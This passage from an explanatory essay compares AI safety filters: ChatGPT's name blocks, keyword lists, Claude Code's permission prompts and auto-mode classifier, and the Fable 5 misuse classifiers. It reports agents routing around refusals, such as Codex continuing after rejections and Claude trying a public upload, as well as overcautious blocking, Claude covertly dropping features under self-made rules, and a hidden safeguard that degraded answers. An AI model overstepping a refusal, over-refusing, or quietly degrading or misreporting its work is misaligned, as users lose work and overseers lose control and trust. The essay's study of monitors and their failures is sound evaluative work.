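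Users found that indirect requests also failed if the answer would have contained the name, but IFLScience found that "David Meyer" caused no problem. One user reported that the model wrote "David Mayer" normally through the API, according to The Express Tribune's *Bizarre ChatGPT bug prevents its from mentioning the word 'David Mayer'*. The model could evidently produce the name, and a separate filter in the chatbot blocked it.

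OpenAI didn't respond to reporters at first. By Tuesday, 3 December, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again, and press reports quoted the company saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The other five names remained blocked, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI wouldn't explain why.

Some of the likely reasons for the blocks are public. In 2023, Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue over ChatGPT output that listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes (Fortune, 2023). A reader noticed the block on Hood's name about a month later, a year and a half before the "David Mayer" reports, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. Turley, a law professor, had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Scorza,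 an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to have OpenAI delete personal data. Nobody had a good explanation for the blocks on Zittrain's and Faber's names.

Blocking a person's name is an easy way to answer such complaints. European data protection law requires companies to take "every reasonable" step to erase or correct false personal data without delay, as Smith (2025) reports in an article on a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer. But a language model doesn't keep its claims about a person in a record that someone can look up and correct. Blocking the name stops the false claim immediately, along with every true statement about the person, including, in Hood's case, the statement that he had reported the bribes.

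Because OpenAI gave no reason, users came up with their own. 404 Media counted five threads about the name on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories, where many users linked it to David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to a banking family that features in many antisemitic theories. Others concluded that ChatGPT protected the powerful. Turley didn't know why ChatGPT blocked his name. ChatGPT suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" when The Independent asked it about "David Mayer". This was a guess, because a model has no special knowledge of a filter added on top of it.

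Users also noticed that Google's Gemini could discuss all the names, so anyone who needed an answer had an obvious alternative. Nobody seems to have counted how many people switched. The users who posted were mostly trying to find out why ChatGPT wouldn't discuss the names, and someone who only wanted information about the theatre historian David Mayer may have reacted differently.

OpenAI had less reason to stay silent here than a company has with a weapons filter, where an explanation could help an attacker. Naming the people who had complained would have drawn attention to them, but a message that ChatGPT could not discuss this person would have revealed little that users couldn't discover by typing the name. Users would also have learned from it that rephrasing the question was pointless.

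### Why a word list errs in both directions

A word list compares strings of characters, so it can't tell what a sentence means. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects news sentences that contain commonly blocked words. In one, the writer longs to swear loudly after two weeks with the in-laws. In another, a man "reportedly called her a 'terrorist' when they first met". Both would set off the filter just as a threat would. Filtering by topic works no better because, as *A Web of Hate* (2017) points out, hateful groups and the people they attack often discuss the same topics.

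A listed word's precision is the share of its uses that are harmful, which is tiny for an ordinary word. Suppose a million code suggestions include 200 offensive ones, and the word "gender" appears in 2,000 suggestions, 10 of them offensive. Blocking the word produces 10 correct flags and 1,990 false alarms, a precision of 0.5%. It also misses the other 190 offensive suggestions, so its recall is 5%. Developers of a classifier could try to separate the 10 from the 1,990 by context, but developers of a word list can only include the word or leave it out.

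Adding more words catches more of the 190, but each new word also has harmless uses. The list can never be complete, because people can always choose another word or spelling. Hate groups often avoid profanity to escape simple filters and appear respectable, according to *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022). *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) describes two early filters on text from the language model GPT-2. The game *AI Dungeon* replaced 114 profane words with asterisks unless the player switched the filter off, but its list lacked "goddamned". Another project tried to block hate speech with a list of 5,763,399 words and phrases, including invented ones such as "bastardistic".

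ChatGPT's name filter also blocked both too much and too little. It blocked the name "David Mayer" whichever David Mayer the user meant, but it didn't stop false claims about people who weren't on the list, such as the Norwegian in the murder case.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in four filters that developers use to clean training data, two of which are word lists. Two annotators read 500 web sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That implies a precision of about 12%, but the sample doesn't represent ordinary text because it deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

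The errors also depended on the words on each list. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of those mentioning cisgender people, because it lacked the relevant words.

Replacing the list with a classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three classifiers built as output filters, and the annotators would have kept 91.3% of what these flagged. Two of the three agreed fairly closely with the list of sexual terms, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier can apparently learn to rely on the same words as a list. Users later complained that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 behaved like keyword filters.

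### Why fixed patterns work on code

Static analyzers look for fixed patterns as well, and some of their checks are almost never wrong. The author of this line of Python wanted the program to stop if a price isn't positive:

```
assert (price > 0, "price must be positive")
```

The parentheses turn the condition and the message into a pair of values, which Python always treats as true, so the program carries on whatever the price is. Pylint checks for this mistake. It first breaks the code down according to Python's grammar, so it won't confuse the line with a comment that contains the word "assert". Under Python's rules, nothing elsewhere in the program can make the test work.

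Rewording also has a different effect in code, because removing the parentheses both clears the warning and repairs the test, whereas a reworded insult is still insulting. Developers could often write the same bug in a form that the analyzer doesn't recognise, but they seldom have a reason to try.

Engineers who write code checks, such as Google's, can also drop unreliable patterns, because nobody expects a single check to find every bug. Someone writing a word list has few reliable patterns to choose from. Even slurs have harmless uses, since people quote them and the groups they target sometimes reclaim them.

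Matching patterns in code is unreliable when the fault depends on something outside the pattern, as with Bandit's warning about shell commands. Copilot's word list had a more basic problem because it ignored what the code did. Renaming the variable `gender` to `g` throughout a program would have satisfied the filter without changing the program's behaviour. The list was meant for judging how a human reader would react to the text, and Python's grammar doesn't help with that.

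### What the products use now, and where word lists remain

Copilot now has a filter that looks for suggestions that repeat existing code. This task is better suited to pattern matching, because a program can detect repetition by comparing text. GitHub tried this during Copilot's early development, when it searched 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial for sequences of words and punctuation that also occurred in the training code (GitHub, 2021).

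*Overcoming Content Filtering in GitHub Copilot*, a forum post from the time of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1, describes the later version. If an organisation turns the filter on, Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code (about 150 characters) with public code on GitHub and hides any match or near match. Copilot still filters inappropriate language, though the post doesn't say whether it uses a word list.

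The post's author estimates that the matching filter blocks less than 1% of their chat conversations, usually when a request is very generic, and recommends making the request more specific to the project. The filter can annoy users even when it correctly detects a match. Thousands of projects may contain the same routine test, so a developer may see no harm in a suggested test that matches public code. One commenter said that Copilot blocked a simple request for code on an unfamiliar platform, but a JetBrains tool completed the same request when given the same wording.

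OpenAI's newer documents describe ChatGPT safeguards that depend on the subject of a conversation, such as the setting for sensitive content and the transfer of some conversations to other models. It is unclear whether ChatGPT still blocks any names.

Word lists remain common where mistakes do little harm or go unnoticed. Developers have used them to clean training data, where a false alarm removes a document but users never see a block. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, excluded every document containing a word from a list that included "sex". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Researchers also use word patterns to measure behaviour. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) uses them to detect users' abuse of chatbots, including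 16 patterns for profanity, some written to catch words with repeated letters.

Moderators of online communities still use word lists too. In 2026, Microsoft blocked the word "Microslop" in its Copilot server on the chat platform Discord. According to PC Gamer, users at first got around the block by writing "Microsl0p", with a zero, and Microsoft then began restricting access to the server.

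## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code's permission prompts were even less selective than Copilot's word list. By default, the agent asked before every file edit and every Bash shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The user could approve the action, reject it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again" (Anthropic, *Configure permissions*). This arrangement is now called Manual mode.

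Because the prompts covered every command, their recall and false alarm rate were both 100%, and their precision equaled the base rate of dangerous commands. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 prompts in 1,000 concern harmless commands. A user who spends five seconds on each prompt spends about 83 minutes answering prompts per dangerous command.

### What users approved and rejected

Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 account, and 97% according to its August announcement. The reported rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%, perhaps because the agent improved, users became less careful, or Anthropic counted differently.

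A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work.

The contrast shows that the same people push back on some requests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. In it, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% when it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan is the natural place to correct a misunderstanding, so users would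 probably reject more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

### Standing permissions and skipped checks

Many users stopped the prompts from appearing. A user can write a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and the rule can be narrow or broad:

```
Bash(git status)
Bash(python:*)
```

The first rule approves one command, which reports the state of a code repository. The second approves any command that starts with `python`. A Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so the second rule is almost the same as approving every command.

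According to Anthropic's announcement, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for Bash commands as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the second one above. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if those are shares of all users, or about half did if they are shares of rule writers. Either way, the permissions were broader than the typical code suppression, since more than half of the Pylint comments in open-source projects covered a single line.

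Narrow rules probably don't prevent many prompts, because each rule covers only one exact command and an agent keeps writing new ones.

Sixty-two percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command or had used the mode that turns off all permission checks at least once. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off. The approval rates therefore cover only the prompts that remained after many users had pre-approved their routine commands.

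*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, so even an attentive user can't judge the request without opening the file. The 80 cases don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without damage.

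### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best evidence that people approve commands without reading them comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who were hired through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they didn't know which behaviour was being evaluated.

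Permission prompts stopped the planted command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, the classifier that has since replaced them, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts can also be used to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

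Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode's classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like habituation, the gradual loss of attention to a repeated signal. It could also be partly a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts had clicked quickly from the start. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. They may have already become habituated in their ordinary work.

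The testers may also have had no reason to care if a command wiped the test environment, since their own files were not at risk. Under the rule that weighs precision and loss against effort, approving everything would then make sense. Developers working on their own projects might catch far more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The company was also arguing for a new default, and it didn't report in its announcement how many harmless commands the testers rejected. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better under fairer conditions, but the 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch in their own work.

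People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

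Yan's participants had several advantages. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language that gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved. They had just answered questions about which actions an assistant should take on its own. And 39% of the actions were unwanted, so reading a prompt was often worthwhile. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a long session has much less reason to expect the next prompt to matter. Most of the unwanted actions in Yan's study were milder than a destructive shell command.

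Another 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10, whereas Claude Code's users granted broad permissions after experience with the prompts. The two groups differ in many ways, but people may well ask for control in advance and give it up once they see how much clicking it involves. Yan's participants with standing rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, a smaller share than those who decided on each action individually. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

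### How carefully developers say they read

Developers say they are more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

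Most respondents said they adjusted their attention to the risk, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when a dangerous request looks harmless, as a command like `python3 setup.py` can.

Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that chance could explain. But developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without close review.

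Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. People who rely heavily on agents may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, and the adjustment may not have fully captured this. Still, the result gives little reason to think that warning users about the risks would make them read the prompts.

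Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and neither sample represents developers in general. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead used records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code on GitHub, comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% over each reviewer's history, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The AI agents may have been writing better code, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, but the study had no measure of code quality.

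Some users who turn off permission prompts still supervise the agent. Wu and colleagues cite usage records from millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have found it more useful to watch the work and step in than to approve each command.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier handles most approvals. In an example from Anthropic's March account, a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are outdated copies of the code that developers had set aside for separate work. The agent finds branches that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

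Fixed rules allow actions that can do little harm without sending them to the classifier. Claude can always read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes with version control. Narrow permissions that the user has granted still apply, but auto mode disables broad ones such as `Bash(python:*)` because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

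The command to delete branches goes to a fast first check, which answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the command, a second check examines the same information, reasoning step by step. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade them to approve the command. They also don't receive the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

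The second check compares the command with more than 20 rules about what to block, the exceptions to those rules, and what the user asked for. A request to clean up old branches is too vague to authorise an irreversible deletion on a shared server, so the classifier blocks the deletion. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. It can then ask the user which branches to delete. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

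Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. The company measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The first check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged later.

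In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the history of a shared repository. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant, which the classifier can only infer.

### Moving the cost of a false alarm from the user to the machine

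The same formula as before gives the precision of the whole system. Suppose a million actions would each have required a prompt in Manual mode, and 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous.

| Check | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| First check alone | 934 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Both checks | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |

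About five in six blocks would be false alarms, or more if dangerous actions are rarer.

Coverity's customers had to examine each warning themselves, and they lost patience at a precision of 70%. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, however, the agent usually tries another way, and the user may never notice. In the example, each correct block comes with nearly five mistaken ones. If a retry takes the agent 20 seconds, the false alarms add about a minute and a half of machine time for each dangerous action stopped. The agent also doesn't start ignoring the filter after repeated false alarms, and in the experiment with paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed the same however long the session ran.

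Showing people fewer prompts would not necessarily have worked as well. In Yan's experiment, a third group of 44 participants used a model that allowed 8 of the 18 actions and asked them about the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones. Although 70% of their prompts were for unwanted actions, these participants blocked only 53.9% of those actions, no better than the participants who saw all 18. The comparison covers a single short session, and a more precise system might have preserved people's attention over weeks of use.

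Retries still have drawbacks. The alternative may be slower or worse than the original command, and the classifier uses computing power, though Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for it in August. Some false alarms also still reach the user. An agent that needs a particular result will try several similar commands, and a classifier that wrongly blocks one may well block the next. Three false blocks in a row may therefore be more common than the 0.4% rate would imply if blocks were independent.

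timwei (2026), in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, describes a block that ended with the user doing the work. Claude had failed to upload an article to GitHub and suspected that the computer was using the wrong one of two accounts. When it tried to look through the stored login details, auto mode blocked it for searching for credentials. Claude stopped and gave timwei two commands to run by hand, after which the upload worked. The block may have been a false alarm, since the search served the user's request, but an agent that goes through stored passwords can also find ones meant for something else. Either way, it cost the user only a moment, and it came with a reason.

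Such interruptions seem to be much rarer than the old prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to turn off the checks altogether.

About 10% of Gusto's sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Sessions of that length could produce Gusto's figure even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

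### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity tested.

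This evidence comes from people's own work, so it avoids the main weakness of the experiment. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't include the number of flagged sessions of each kind. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Nothing suggests the real flagging rates differed in this way, but the comparison can't rule it out.

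Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where mistakes do more damage, and others because they were new to the tool. A stronger test would assign users to a mode at random and count harmful actions in all their sessions, flagged or not.

### Objections to the new default

Anthropic's *permission modes* now lists auto mode as the default for everyone using a recent version of Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code. Users can still switch back to Manual mode.

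The change's effect on safety depends on what a user did before. Someone who had turned off all checks gains a filter that catches most dangerous actions. For someone who carefully read every prompt, Anthropic concedes in its March account that auto mode is "arguably a regression". The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Careful reviewers appear to be a minority, but they probably include some of the people with the most to lose. A default also affects people who don't know they can change it.

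Simon Willison, an independent developer, wrote on his weblog in August that he fully accepted the case against constant approval prompts. But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands in the company's experiment, and wanted more independent confirmation of its security claims. He preferred to run agents where they can't reach anything valuable. Outside testing has begun. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests.

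Another objection is that users may not know what an agent does after they refuse a request. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had rejected several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but carried on with the task, and the user couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had got around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that the agent should use a different file, or that it should do nothing that requires the password.

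Auto mode makes this distinction more important because the agent looks for another route after every block, usually without the user watching. The instruction not to get around a block helps only if the agent interprets it as the user would. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. If the classifier had missed it, the user would have needed a record of the agent's actions to find out. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted such records kept permanently, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

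## The misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Ordinary users of Claude Fable 5 cannot switch off its misuse classifiers, whereas Claude Code's users can go back to Manual mode if they dislike auto mode. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers screening requests on subjects where it believed the model could help someone do serious damage. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed, at the same time, but only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

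### How a flagged request reaches a weaker model

At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it in place of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice about the switch. Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next most capable model, and the company argued that an answer from it was far better than a refusal.

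Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back can set off the classifier again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a flag. Users can turn off the automatic switch, but not the check itself. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic tells users who return to Fable that editing the earlier message often helps. This is sensible advice after a false alarm, but an attacker would also try editing the message.

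A fallback to Opus gives harmless users less reason to look for a way around the filter than a refusal does. Suppose an answer from Fable would save someone 60 minutes of work, an answer from Opus would save 50, and rewording the request takes 15. Rewording is worthwhile after a refusal, but after a fallback it would take 15 minutes to save another 10. An attacker who needs something only Fable can do gets no more from the fallback than from a refusal, so offering the fallback reduces protection very little. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves, so they have more reason to go elsewhere.

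### What the safety margin was for

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin on Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also makes most bypasses less useful, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

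Anthropic blocked nearly everything in biology, partly because Mythos 5 had shown a skill that could help someone design a dangerous virus. In a test, it predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it beat specialised models although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. Another reason was that harmful and useful work can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from a component of snake venom.

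Anthropic could have refined the classifier before the release, but estimated that this would delay the model by weeks or months. For a biologist, a Fable that won't answer biology questions is hardly worse than no Fable at all, and everyone else got the model sooner. The argument for releasing early is weaker for people whose unrelated requests triggered the biology classifier by mistake.

A margin should be judged only by the flags it adds. Suppose that 100 of the requests a classifier screens are harmful. A narrow classifier catches 90 of them and raises 10,000 false alarms, while a wide one catches 99 and raises 100,000. Precision falls from 0.9% to 0.1%, but even the lower figure overstates how well the wide margin performs, because it stops only nine more harmful requests and adds 90,000 false alarms, or 10,000 for each extra catch. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to do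 this calculation for Fable 5.

### Harmless requests that set off the classifiers

The day after the launch, the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. The question soon got a normal answer, according to the newsletter's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that Claude Code switched to Opus at the start of essentially every session on his account. In one session, his only message was "hello!" and Claude had read none of his files. Something else attached to his account may have triggered the classifier, but he had no way of finding out. He also called the switch silent, although Anthropic had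 promised a notice.

Rob Patro develops salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity. He wanted Fable to help translate the program from C++ into Rust, and wrote a detailed plan with instructions for testing. Patro (2026) recalls in *Fable is not a useful model* that the classifier flagged the request immediately. The task was ordinary software engineering, and Opus models had already helped him translate several other programs from his laboratory. Presumably the classifier reacted to the biology in the description.

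A small informal test published under the name seconds0 shows that the false alarms were uneven. Fable received 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard collection of academic exams, 15 per subject.

| Questions | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| All subjects tested | 43 of 120 |

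Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With so few questions, the gap between high-school biology and virology could easily be chance, but the gap between biology and mathematics could not. Anthropic had said that Fable would fall back on most biology requests, so the filter was deliberately wide and the biology result is what the company intended. The flags on "hello!" and on Patro's translation, however, look like mistakes even by the filter's standard.

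Anthropic reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a higher rate on harder material, with the testing firm Artificial Analysis recording a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of economically useful work.

The 5% is a share of sessions, so it can't be compared directly with rates for single requests. If a session has 20 requests, each equally likely to cause a flag, a 5% session rate means the classifiers flag about 0.26% of requests. That would be about five times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for an earlier system with a narrower purpose.

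An average rate also doesn't show which users get flagged. If 3% of sessions concern biology and all of them fall back, along with 1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 4%. Most users would rarely notice the filter, but a biologist would never get to use the model. Even a filter that frustrated only 1% of Claude users would affect 180,000 to 300,000 people, based on The Register's figure of 18 to 30 million users.

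Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release "super exciting" but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

Security specialists also objected that a filter which can't distinguish defence from attack mostly hinders defenders. Attackers and defenders both look for weaknesses in a program, and both may want to know whether a published attack would work on it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He pointed out that criminals don't have to ask for approval, because they can use models without such checks.

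### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which gave users no notice. Anthropic designed it to detect requests about developing cutting-edge AI models, such as building the systems used to train them, and to make Fable's answers to them worse. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, quotes the methods from the model's system card, the document that describes its safety testing. They included altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and making small changes to its trained parameters.

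Readers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, far less than the visible fallbacks. The safeguard still caused much more anger than the fallbacks did. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

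Anthropic backed down the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard had some merit. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the attempt failed and can keep changing the request until the notice stops appearing, but learns much less from a plausible, weakened answer. Anthropic could therefore aim the hidden version at a narrow set of requests, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

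But a hidden intervention affects many more people than those whose answers it changes. Anyone who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. Researchers who measure what models can do couldn't be sure they were testing Fable at full strength. Users who see a fallback can send the request to another model, complain about a false alarm or at least distrust the answer, but the hidden version took these choices away. The only harmless users who benefited were those whom a wider, visible filter would have flagged by mistake.

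The suspicion continued after the policy ended. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer who had once done contract work for Anthropic, complained that Claude models tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research when the model was running, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. As a result, Fable 5.2 was about as capable as Opus 5.5 at those tasks.

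The head of a dating company accused Claude of secretly dropping users' skin-tone preferences from one feature and undermining another that estimated IQ. Anthropic thought some reports like this were cases of "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Pearl reports that screenshots of the old system card were circulating at the time. Users might have complained about such behaviour anyway, but having a documented example of hidden degradation must have made an innocent explanation harder for them to believe.

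### More flags on code, then fewer on biology

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both new models after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. The controls would have required Anthropic to block every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

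Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reported. The letter was about the export controls, not the classifiers, but the worry behind it was similar. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

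Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but admitted that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic believed that weaker models could do the same defensive work, so the new classifier seems to have added little direct protection in exchange for these extra false flags. It may have been a condition of getting the model back, which mattered much more to most users.

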